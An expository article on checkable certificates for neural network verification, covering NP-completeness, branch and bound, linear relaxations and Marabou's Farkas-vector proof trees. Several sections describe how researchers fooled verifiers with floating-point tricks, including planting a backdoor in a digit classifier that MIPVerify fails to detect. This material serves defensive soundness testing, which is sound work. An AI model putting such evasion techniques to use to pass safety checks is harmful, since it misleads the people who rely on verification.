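# Checkable certificates for neural network verification results

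## Neural network verification, certificates and checkers

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated range. A program that attempts such a proof is called a verifier. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that are tried. Engineers would like guarantees that cover the whole range for networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices. Researchers have held a yearly contest between verifiers, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round and ranks thirteen tools.

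A neural network verifier is a large program and can be wrong. If it finds an input on which the network violates the property being checked, it outputs that input, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on it. If it finds none, it usually reports only that result, which the user has to trust. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends one verifier, Marabou, to also output a certificate, which is data that a much simpler program, the checker, can use to confirm that no violation exists. Isac and colleagues knew of no earlier neural network verifier that did this.

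### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The output layer computes weighted sums in the same way but applies no activation function. The most common activation function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with one linear function for each combination of active and inactive neurons that can occur.

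Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at an image it classifies correctly if changing the input values by at most a small number epsilon each never alters the classification. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) write this as an implication in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*: if every coordinate of x lies within epsilon of the original image, then the score of the correct class at x exceeds the score of every other class. The allowed inputs form a box around the image, with one dimension per input value.

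Other properties come from the engineering of a particular system. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, consists of networks that choose one of five advisories for an aircraft from five measurements of its position relative to an intruder. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one required property, which is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

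To check a property, a verifier searches for an allowed input that makes the network violate it. The answer to this verification query is SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none exists, which means the property holds. Both terms come from logic solvers. For a classifier with ten classes, the robustness query is whether any of the nine wrong classes can score at least as high as the right one for some input in the box.

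The user supplies the network in ONNX format and the query in VNN-LIB format, and the verifier translates both into mathematical constraints, a step called encoding. The query is easy to get wrong. The VNN-LIB file describes the violation, so the user has to negate the desired property by hand, and for a small image classifier the file can run to a couple of thousand lines, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out.

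### A network small enough to verify by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. It is a simplified version of an example by Isac and colleagues, who also put an upper limit on y and extra bounds on the hidden values.

- Inputs: x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1]
- First neuron: b1 = x1 − x2, f1 = ReLU(b1)
- Second neuron: b2 = −2·f1, f2 = ReLU(b2)
- Output: y = f2

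The query is whether y can be at least 0.25. The value of b1 ranges from 2 − 1 = 1 to 3 − (−1) = 4, so the first neuron is active on every allowed input and f1 = b1. Then b2 lies between −8 and −2, so the second neuron is always inactive and f2 = 0. Therefore y is 0 on every allowed input, and the answer is UNSAT. A certificate for this answer has to give an argument like this one in a form that a program can follow without having to find the argument itself.

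### Why UNSAT is the hard answer to check

If the query had instead asked whether y can be at most 0.1, the answer would be SAT, because the input (2, 0) gives b1 = 2, f1 = 2, b2 = −4, f2 = 0 and y = 0. Checking a SAT answer means running the network once on the violating input, and the organisers of VNN-COMP do this with every such input that a tool submits. Only rounding complicates this check, because computers work with finite precision and an input very close to the boundary may count as a violation in one implementation and not in another. Ladner and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output but none on the input range, and they do not count a violation that needs the tolerance as evidence against a tool that answered UNSAT.

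An UNSAT answer is a claim about every point in the box, and over the real numbers there are infinitely many. Digital inputs are finite in number but can still be too numerous to test one by one. A 28 by 28 greyscale image in which each pixel may stay the same or move one level up or down has up to 3^784 variants, roughly 10^374. Running the network on a million of them without finding a violation does not prove that none exists.

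In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence whose length grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem and that a program can check in polynomial time. The verification query for ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as any other problem in NP. Guy Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired them.

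One gap in the 2017 argument was that it put no limit on the length of the violating input, the obvious evidence for SAT, although a real number can have endlessly many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list recording whether each neuron is active. With the list fixed, all constraints are linear, and linear programming (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) finds a violating input or rules one out in polynomial time. So whenever a violating input exists, one with a short description also exists.

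The proof of the other half of the result, hardness, translates 3SAT into a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of clauses with three literals each. The translation has to force each real-valued input to be 0 or 1, but the component that Katz and colleagues built for this allowed every value between 0 and 1. The repaired component computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

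The query stays NP-hard even when the network is shallow or narrow. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows it for deep networks whose layers are only four neurons wide.

If every UNSAT answer had a certificate of polynomial length that a checker could process in polynomial time, then deciding whether a property holds on all allowed inputs would be in NP. That problem is complete for coNP, the class of complements of NP problems, so NP would equal coNP. Isac and colleagues draw this conclusion about their own certificates. Whether NP equals coNP is an open problem, but most complexity theorists expect that it does not. If they are right, any certificate format that can be checked in polynomial time needs more than polynomial length for some UNSAT answers. This limit applies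 to the worst case. The hand proof above took only a few lines, and the length of certificates for the queries people actually ask has to be measured.

### How verifiers reach an UNSAT answer

Most verifiers that can settle a query completely use some form of branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues showed that several separately designed tools were variants of this search. The verifier first rewrites the query so that the network has a single output that is positive exactly when the property holds; in the running example, that output would be 0.25 − y. It then computes a lower bound on the output over the whole input range. If the bound is above zero, the property holds and the search ends. If not, the verifier divides the query in two and computes a bound for each part. It can cut the input box in half, or it can make a case split by picking a neuron whose state is still open and assuming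 it is active in one part (b ≥ 0 and f = b) and inactive in the other (b ≤ 0 and f = 0). The added assumption tightens the bounds. A case closes once its bound rules out a violation, and when all cases have closed, the answer is UNSAT. If the verifier finds a concrete input whose output is zero or less, it stops with SAT. In the worst case, n open neurons lead to 2^n cases, which is over a billion for n = 30, so much effort goes into choosing good splits.

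The bounds usually come from a linear relaxation. The problem is hard because the graph of ReLU has a kink at zero. If a neuron's input b is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the verifier can replace the equation f = ReLU(b) with three linear conditions: f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, and f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l). The last condition bounds f by the straight line joining the two ends of the graph, and together the three enclose a triangle with the graph along its lower edges. Ehlers introduced this approximation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). With l = −1 and u = 3, the true output at b = 0 is 0, but the triangle permits anything up to 0.75. The triangle contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce, so a violation that the relaxation excludes cannot happen in the network. The method is therefore sound, meaning that it never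 declares a false property true. But the relaxation may admit a violation that the network does not, in which case the result is inconclusive and the verifier must split. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) extends the approach to curved activation functions.

Solving a linear program for every bound takes too long on large networks. Bound propagation, which carries the bounds through the network layer by layer, is faster. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines it with branch and bound on graphics processors. The hand calculation for the running example used the crudest form of bound propagation, with a plain interval for each value. It needed no split because the intervals determined whether each of the two neurons was active.

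### Certificates, checkers and the trusted base

Computer scientists worked with answers that come with proofs long before they verified neural networks. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys algorithms that output, with each result, an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted that result. For a neural network verifier, a certificate is data that accompanies an UNSAT answer so that another program, the checker, can confirm the answer. The checker accepts or rejects the certificate, which many papers call a proof.

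Solvers for propositional logic offer the clearest small example, which Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, works through. Take two true-or-false variables and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment meets all four conditions. The certificate has two steps. The first step states that x is true and lists conditions 1 and 2 as its basis. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true, which would violate condition 2. The second step states a contradiction and lists the first step and conditions 3 and 4 as its basis. Since x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true, which violates condition 4. Because each step lists what it relies on, the checker never has to search. Branch and bound can be certified in the same way. The verifier can record which splits it made and why each case closed, and the checker can retrace the search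 without needing a method for choosing splits.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) name two conditions for certificate checking to be worthwhile. The checker must be significantly simpler than the verifier, and that simplicity must make it possible to give strong guarantees that the checker's own code is correct. They consider it nearly infeasible to prove an entire mature verifier correct. Meeting the first condition does not automatically meet the second. Komendantskaya (2025) recounts in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that the original checker for Marabou, a C++ program, prompted the same concerns about rounding and bugs that had led to the use of certificates.

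It is important to be explicit about the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. The verifier is not part of it, because a sound checker will reject any faulty certificate that the verifier produces. A rejection shows only that this certificate fails to establish the property, not that the property is false. The trusted base does include the checker, the compiler and hardware it relies on, its arithmetic, and the mathematical theorem that connects a valid certificate to the claim. It usually includes the encoding too. If the program that reads the network file misreads a layer, the checker may well accept a valid proof about a different network.

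The list of components that must be trusted can be long even where people have worked hard to shorten it. Philipp's checkers, which handle logic solvers and not neural networks, come with proofs of their own soundness, some of them in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which people write programs and mathematical statements and a machine checks the proofs about them. Users must still trust the core of Isabelle, two compilers, the parsers that read input files, the code that prints the verdict, and human review of the specifications. In one test with deliberately planted errors, a checker with two exit commands swapped still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp also reports soundness defects in three proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim.

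### "Certified robustness" in machine learning

In the machine-learning literature, results called "certified" usually come without a checkable certificate. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports certified accuracy, which is based on the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves robustness. The paper is about certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier will succeed on it more often. Earlier methods trained against a sound upper bound on the worst-case error, while the leading ones now use approximations that are not sound bounds. These approximations don't invalidate the reported certified accuracy, because it comes from running the verifier after training, but that accuracy depends entirely on the verifier being correct.

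Other papers use "certificate" to mean a number. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a verifier provides a robustness certificate when its lower bound on the margin between the right class and the others is positive. The same paper also describes randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, as producing a probabilistic certificate. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues note that different communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently, and define a certificate as a radius around an input within which the classification cannot change. They calculate this radius by dividing the gap between the two highest scores by a quantity proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its scores can change.

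Of these, the radius is the closest to being checkable, since anyone can redo the division, but they must still trust the code that computed the Lipschitz constant. A verifier's bound is harder to check, because a sceptical reader can only rerun the verifier or run a different one and compare the answers.

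## Verifiers that gave wrong answers

A verifier can give unsound answers even when its method is sound, because the program that implements the method can be faulty. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou answered UNSAT on every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Those answers later proved unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou called. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show how easily such an error can go unnoticed. The competition scores an UNSAT answer as correct unless some tool submits a valid violating input, and none of the competing tools found one in that benchmark.

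To expose false UNSAT answers, researchers therefore build queries for which they already know that a violation exists.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The computer rounds the result of every operation to fit, so the order of additions can change the answer. Adding 2020 to 10^20 leaves 10^20 unchanged, so 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 0, while 10^20 − 10^20 + 2020 gives 2020.

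*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) used this effect against MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning one that can in principle settle every query. MIPVerify turns the query into a mixed-integer linear program (linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) and passes it to a general-purpose solver, which may reorder sums in ways the user cannot see or control. Zombori and colleagues designed a small network in which one neuron adds a huge number, subtracts the same number and then adds 1. When they ran the network, it added the 1 last and so kept it, but the solver's calculation lost the 1, and MIPVerify missed every input that the network assigns to the other class. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and MIPVerify wrongly returned UNSAT every time.

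They then used the same trick to add a backdoor to a classifier of handwritten digits. Slightly brightening one corner pixel changed the predicted digit. The allowed range included that change, so every test image had a misclassified version in that range, and MIPVerify should have reported an error rate of 100%. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor.

Weights this large do not normally arise in training, so the experiment does not show that MIPVerify errs often on ordinary networks. Such errors matter when the supplier of a network has a reason to want it to pass verification. Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence against the attack, changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size before verification. About half of such changes disable the backdoor. In one altered copy where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it on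 98.3% of the test images. The researchers offer this defence only against their own attack and expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

### Rounding inside the network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify without tampering with the network. They trained one network on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs, and ran both with five convolution routines. Convolution applies the same weighted sum to each patch of an image. The routines compute the same mathematical function but arrange the operations differently, so they make different rounding errors.

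For each image, Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust. At that brightness, some image in the allowed range has almost equal scores for two classes, so a rounding error can change which score is higher. They searched around that image for one that the running network misclassified. With 32 images from each dataset and five routines, they made 320 attempts, of which 82 succeeded. With a routine that used matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, 8 of 64 attempts succeeded, compared with 32 of 64 for the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate. These rates apply only to images that Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved to the edge of robustness.

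Jia and Rinard had less success with CROWN, a verifier that uses bound propagation and cannot settle every query. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the adjusted ones, because its approximate bounds were too loose for such close cases. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves. Verifiers often merge layers whose neurons are always active into a single layer, which changes the order of the arithmetic. They exploited this difference in their network, and the attack worked with all five routines.

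Jia and Rinard reject the obvious remedy of a safety margin, such as verifying a range of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because whoever designs the network can scale the scores and their rounding errors by any amount.

### Networks with hidden violations

Programming errors are harder to provoke on purpose because nobody knows in advance where they are. The networks in SoundnessBench contain planted violations that are meant to be hard to find quickly. Most verifiers start with an attack, a fast search for a violating input, and attempt a proof only if the attack fails, so a violation that is easy to find would never test the proof code.

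Zhou and colleagues generated random inputs with random labels and, for half of them, picked a point close to the edge of the allowed box to serve as the planted violation. They trained each network on the sum of two objectives:

- **Misclassify the planted points.** The target was a lead of only 0.01 for the wrong class, because a larger lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.
- **Classify everything else in the boxes correctly.** The authors attacked the network throughout training and trained it to give the right answer on the inputs that the attacks produced.

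The two objectives conflict, and training on each new set of attack inputs tended to undo earlier progress. Keeping the attack inputs from the latest 300 rounds of training solved this. In a test on four network settings, no planted violation stayed hidden when only the inputs from the latest round were kept.

After training, they ran much stronger attacks and discarded every query on which an attack found a violation. Of the 260 planted violations, 206 remained, in networks of nine designs. All the networks are small, with 10 to 75 input values and two classes. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

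Zhou and colleagues then tested four verifiers, two of them with two ways of splitting a query and one in two versions, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. Any UNSAT answer on a query with a planted violation is a false proof. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Verifier | Queries with a hidden violation | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
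| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input box | 206 | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input box | 206 | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | tanh, vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | none |

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from an error in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools used to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer moves a window across its input in fixed steps and outputs the mean of the values in each window. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the step always equaled the window's width, so when the two differed, it returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Comparing the two verifiers' answers would not have revealed it, because both gave the same ten false proofs when splitting on neurons.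 Marabou's developers suspect that its wrong answers come from how it interacts with part of the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

The zeros in the table for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou are weaker evidence than they look, because these verifiers had little opportunity to make these mistakes. Neither proved anything on the average-pooling and tanh networks, even for queries without a planted violation, and neither supports the vision transformers.

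SoundnessBench also misses smaller errors, so a verifier could contain a serious bug and still pass. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking their bounds, and no false proof appeared until the bounds were shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When they instead made the verifiers skip randomly chosen cases during branch and bound, no false proof appeared until the verifiers skipped 38% to 45% of the cases.

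The competition adopted a version of the benchmark in 2025. The correct answer to every query in that version is SAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so an UNSAT answer most likely means a bug.

### Networks built from logic formulas

Edoardo Manino proposed the SAT ReLU benchmark, which needs no training. Each network encodes a logic formula, and whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula is known in advance. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains the construction, which extends the one Katz and colleagues used in their hardness proof.

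The four conditions from the earlier certificate example (x or y, x or not y, not x or y, not x or not y) show how this can work. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the condition "x or y", a hidden neuron computes ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 1 if both variables are false and 0 otherwise. Each of the other conditions gets a similar neuron. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so on true-or-false inputs it reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold. Every true-or-false assignment breaks exactly one of the four conditions, so the output is 0 for all of them.

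However, the network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. At x = y = 1/2, all four neurons are 0 and the output is 1, although no assignment satisfies the formula. To exclude such inputs, the network has a second output, which is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs. Each term is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The query is whether the first output can be at least 1 while the second is at most 0, and the answer is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

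The 2026 competition used 100 such networks, half with satisfiable formulas and half with unsatisfiable ones. The formulas had up to 100 variables. An UNSAT answer on a satisfiable formula is wrong even if no competing tool finds the violating input. But every network is fully connected, with a single hidden layer and ReLU activations, so the benchmark could not have exposed the average-pooling error.

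### Errors reported in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. This count does not separate false proofs from other mistakes. A late bug in Agate, a new verifier, corrupted the violating inputs that it submitted with its SAT answers. The organisers rejected these inputs using only their routine check, which runs the network on each submitted input.

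UNSAT answers get no such check. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples inputs, searches near the most promising inputs for extreme outputs, and answers UNSAT if no violation falls within the range of outputs it found. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them in the competition's main track, in the same form as the answers of tools that attempt a proof.

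Some developers have added their own tests. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values inside it with the bounds ACT computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, even if the input doesn't violate the property. The test covers only the sampled inputs, so it can miss a wrong bound.

### Which failures a checker can catch

These failures fall into three kinds. A programming error, such as the one in auto_LiRPA, means that the code does not carry out the method correctly. A rounding error inside the verifier, as in the attack by Zombori and colleagues, can produce a wrong answer even when the method is right. A mismatch occurs when the verifier analyses one function and the computer running the network calculates a slightly different one. The attack by Jia and Rinard relied mainly on mismatch. Some of their 82 cases may also involve errors inside the verifier, because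 MIPVerify's solver rounds too, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

An independent checker that uses exact arithmetic can catch programming errors and rounding errors inside the verifier. Every finite floating-point weight is a fraction, so the checker can convert it without loss and calculate with fractions. Adding 1, a huge number and its negative then gives 1 in any order. If a violating input exists, it satisfies all the constraints of the query, so no sequence of valid steps can derive a contradiction from them. Any certificate claiming that no violation exists must therefore contain a faulty step, and a sound checker will reject it. The checker can do this without being told where the violation is or what went wrong in the verifier, whereas SoundnessBench depends on deliberately planted violations.

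The encoding still has to be right, because a checker that took its description of an average-pooling layer from the verifier's faulty code could accept the false proof.

Exact arithmetic does not fix a mismatch between the mathematical network and the running one. The certificate applies to the mathematical network, which has no rounding, so it can be correct even when the running network fails. If the correct class leads by at least 10^−9 everywhere in the allowed range, a certificate of robustness is valid, but the running network's rounding errors can easily exceed that lead. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, the search succeeded in all 35 cases where the running network's lead at the starting image was below 8.3 × 10^−7, including 18 where the network already misclassified that image. Jia and Rinard conclude that exact results hold only for networks that also run in exact arithmetic,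 and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered this. A certificate for the running network would need constraints that account for the rounding in that implementation.

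## Marabou: proof trees with a contradiction at every leaf

Marabou's search is a form of branch and bound. For each case, it first looks for a solution to the linear constraints alone, ignoring the ReLU functions. If none exists, it closes the case. If it finds a solution that also fits the ReLU functions, the answer is SAT. Otherwise, it splits the case on one neuron. In 2022, Isac and colleagues added a certificate, which is a proof tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node records a case split, and each leaf holds a list of numbers from which the checker can derive a contradiction.

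### The Farkas lemma

Marabou collects all the variables of a query in a vector V: the inputs, the outputs, and the value of every hidden neuron before and after its activation function. The weighted sums in the network become linear equations, written together as A·V = 0, where the matrix A has one row per equation. Each variable also has a lower and an upper bound, written l ≤ V ≤ u. A bias fits into this form as an extra variable whose two bounds are equal. The running example from the first section has three equations:

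1. x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
2. b2 + 2·f1 = 0
3. y − f2 = 0

The bounds are 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 for the inputs, y ≥ 0.25 for the violation, and f1 ≥ 0 and f2 ≥ 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Marabou keeps the conditions f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2) in a separate list.

The certificates rest on a version of Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, that Isac and colleagues adapted to this form. For any A, l and u, exactly one of two things is true:

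- Some V within the bounds satisfies A·V = 0.
- Some vector w makes w·A·V negative for every V within the bounds.

The vector w is called a Farkas vector. It contains one multiplier for each equation, and w·A·V is the sum of the left-hand sides, each multiplied by its entry in w. The two cases exclude each other because a solution V makes every left-hand side zero, so the sum cannot be negative. The lemma also guarantees that a Farkas vector exists whenever the linear constraints have no solution. Every leaf that Marabou closes correctly therefore has a short certificate, with one number per equation, however long the solver took to find the contradiction.

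Checking a Farkas vector needs no search. The checker computes the combined expression c1·v1 + … + cn·vn and finds the largest value it can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one:

Σ (over c_j > 0) c_j·u_j + Σ (over c_j < 0) c_j·l_j

If this number is negative, no values within the bounds can satisfy the equations.

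### How Marabou finds the vectors

Marabou solves its linear programs with Simplex, a standard algorithm that keeps an assignment that satisfies all the equations but may violate some bounds. To repair a violated bound, Simplex adds multiples of equations to one another to find which other variables it can move. It reports that no solution exists when a variable must increase but every other variable in its equation is already at the bound that prevents the increase, or when a variable must decrease and is blocked in the same way.

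Suppose that, in the running example, Marabou has assumed both neurons are active, which adds the equations b1 − f1 = 0 and f2 − b2 = 0 and the bounds b1 ≥ 0 and b2 ≥ 0. Simplex can combine the equations into b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2. Since x1 is at least 2 and x2 is at most 1, b2 is at most −2, which contradicts b2 ≥ 0. Isac and colleagues prove that whenever Simplex reaches UNSAT, some variable has a lower bound above its upper bound, as b2 does here.

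The certificate needs the multipliers that lead from the original equations to the contradictory one. These always exist because simplex only adds multiples of equations. They can be read off by giving each original equation its own extra variable with coefficient 1. In any later equation, the coefficients of these extra variables are the multipliers. In the example, they are −2 for equation 1, −2 for b1 − f1 = 0 and −1 for equation 2, and the sum is −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0.

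In real runs, verifiers constantly tighten bounds and use each new bound to derive others. The contradiction in the example could also emerge this way, by deriving b1 ≥ 1 from the input bounds, then f1 ≥ 1, then b2 ≤ −2. A Simplex run can include many thousands of such steps. Storing a separate proof for each would take a great deal of memory, much of it for bounds that the final contradiction doesn't use.

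Marabou instead keeps two vectors for each variable, f_l for its current lower bound and f_u for its current upper bound. Each vector explains the bound directly from the ground bounds, meaning those in the query itself and those that case splits have added. All the vectors start at zero. When Marabou uses an equation e of the form x_i = Σ c_j·x_j to lower the upper bound of x_i, it also updates the vector:

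f_u(x_i) := Σ (over c_j > 0) c_j·f_u(x_j) + Σ (over c_j < 0) c_j·f_l(x_j) + coef(e)

Here coef(e) stands for the multipliers that produce e from the original equations. The rule for lower bounds mirrors this one. In the three-step derivation, the vector for b1 ≥ 1 has a 1 for equation 1 and 0 elsewhere. The vector for f1 ≥ 1 adds a 1 for b1 − f1 = 0. The vector for b2 ≤ −2 is −2 times the vector for f1 ≥ 1, with −1 added for equation 2, which gives the same multipliers as before. The result no longer uses the intermediate bounds on b1 and f1, so the checker needs only the bounds on x1 and x2.

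With n variables and m equations, Marabou stores two vectors of m numbers for each variable x_i, f_u(x_i) for its current upper bound and f_l(x_i) for its current lower bound. The total is 2·n·m numbers, which matches the O(n·m) space given in the paper and does not grow with the number of tightenings. When the upper bound of some x_i falls below its lower bound, the difference f_u(x_i) − f_l(x_i) is a Farkas vector for the leaf. The space limit applies to the vectors for the current bounds, but the finished certificate has a separate vector for every leaf, so its size depends on the length of the search.

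### A certificate for the running example

At the root of the running example, the linear constraints have a solution. One is x1 = 2, x2 = 0, b1 = f1 = 2, b2 = −4 and f2 = y = 0.25. It satisfies all three equations and all the bounds, but it is impossible in the network because ReLU(−4) is 0 and not 0.25. No Farkas vector exists at this point, so Marabou has to do something about the second neuron. A single case split is enough:

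- Inactive leaf. The split adds b2 ≤ 0 and f2 = 0. In the equation y − f2 = 0, y is at least 0.25 and f2 is 0, so the left side is at least 0.25 and cannot be zero.
- Active leaf. The split adds b2 ≥ 0 and the equation f2 − b2 = 0. Adding y − f2 = 0, f2 − b2 = 0 and b2 + 2·f1 = 0 gives y + 2·f1 = 0. Since y is at least 0.25 and f1 is at least 0, the left side is again at least 0.25.

The lemma requires a sum that is always negative, so the nonzero multipliers in the certificate are negative. With the equations in the order 1, 2, 3 and then f2 − b2 = 0, the Farkas vector is (0, 0, −1) for the inactive leaf and (0, −1, −1, −1) for the active one. The whole certificate consists of these seven numbers and a record of the split. Equation 1 has multiplier zero in both leaves, and neither leaf uses the bounds on x1 and x2. The certificate therefore proves that y stays below 0.25 for every input,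 although the query covered only inputs in the box.

In a deeper tree, the bounds that a split adds become ground bounds for everything below it, and Marabou resets their vectors to zero. The other vectors carry over from the parent node and stay valid because a split can only tighten ground bounds. A carried-over vector may prove a tighter bound than the one Marabou recorded, which does no harm. For example, if an upper bound of 3 was computed as 4 − 1 and a split lowers the 4 to 2, the same vector proves an upper bound of 1.

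### Lemmas for ReLU

A verifier can often avoid a split by reasoning about the ReLU function directly. Isac and colleagues support five rules for a neuron with f = ReLU(b):

| Known bound | New bound |
|---|---|
| f ≥ p, with p positive | b ≥ p |
| b ≥ p, with p positive | f ≥ p |
| f ≤ q | b ≤ q |
| b ≤ q, with q zero or negative | f ≤ 0 |
| b ≤ q, with q positive | f ≤ q |

A Farkas vector alone cannot generally justify these steps, because it combines linear equations and the ReLU function is not linear. Marabou therefore stores each such step in the tree as a lemma, which consists of the new bound, a Farkas vector that proves the known bound, and the name of the rule. The new bound then counts as a ground bound in that node and all its descendants.

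One lemma can replace the split in the running example. Equation 2 and f1 ≥ 0 give b2 ≤ 0, and the fourth rule then gives f2 ≤ 0. With this bound, y − f2 = 0 is contradictory at the root, so the proof tree shrinks to a single node with one lemma. A query can have several valid certificates of different shapes, and checking one does not require finding the shortest.

The checker cannot derive the rules from the certificate, so its programmers have to build them in. An incorrect rule would make the checker accept false proofs, so the rules are part of the trusted base. Each of the five rules follows from the definition of ReLU in a line or two.

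### What the checker does

The checker first compares the query with the constraints at the root of the tree. It then visits the nodes one by one, going down each branch to its end before starting the next. At every node it brings its own list of equations and bounds up to date and performs the checks for that type of node:

- At an inner node, it confirms that the children are exactly the active and inactive cases of a ReLU in the query. A certificate that left out the active case in the running example would fail here.
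- For each lemma, it recomputes the known bound from the Farkas vector and confirms that the named rule allows the new bound.
- At a leaf, it computes the combined expression and confirms that its largest possible value is negative. A leaf may also simply name a variable whose ground bounds already conflict.

The checker uses only additions, multiplications and comparisons. Isac and colleagues point out that avoiding division makes it numerically more stable than the verifier, and they propose treating it as trusted code.

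### The test on ACAS Xu

The evaluation used ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Checking four properties on each of 45 networks gave 180 queries, and Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. Their certificates contained over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves, roughly one in 19,000.

For 97 of the 113 queries, every leaf passed. Nine queries had one rejected leaf each, five had two, one had three, and the last had 55. Isac and colleagues suspect that this last query is inherently numerically difficult, perhaps because some of its equations have very small coefficients.

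A rejected leaf can mean that a violation exists in that case, or only that rounding errors made the Farkas vector invalid. The 77 rejected leaves were therefore checked with cvc5, an SMT solver (a general-purpose program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic). Such solvers typically avoid rounding errors but are much too slow for whole verification queries. cvc5 proved all 77 leaves UNSAT, each in under 20 seconds, so Marabou had closed them correctly even though their Farkas vectors were wrong.

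The repair works because the splits on the path from the root have already removed much of the difficulty by the time Marabou reaches a leaf. More generally, the paper suggests using a fast verifier for most of the search and a precise solver for the few leaves that cause numerical trouble. This enlarges the trusted base, since for those leaves the user relies on cvc5, which is itself a large program. If the solver also outputs a proof, that proof can replace the faulty vector in the tree, and the user no longer has to trust the solver's answer.

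Producing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Some of Marabou's bound-tightening components were turned off for these runs because they could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably does not include the time they would have saved.

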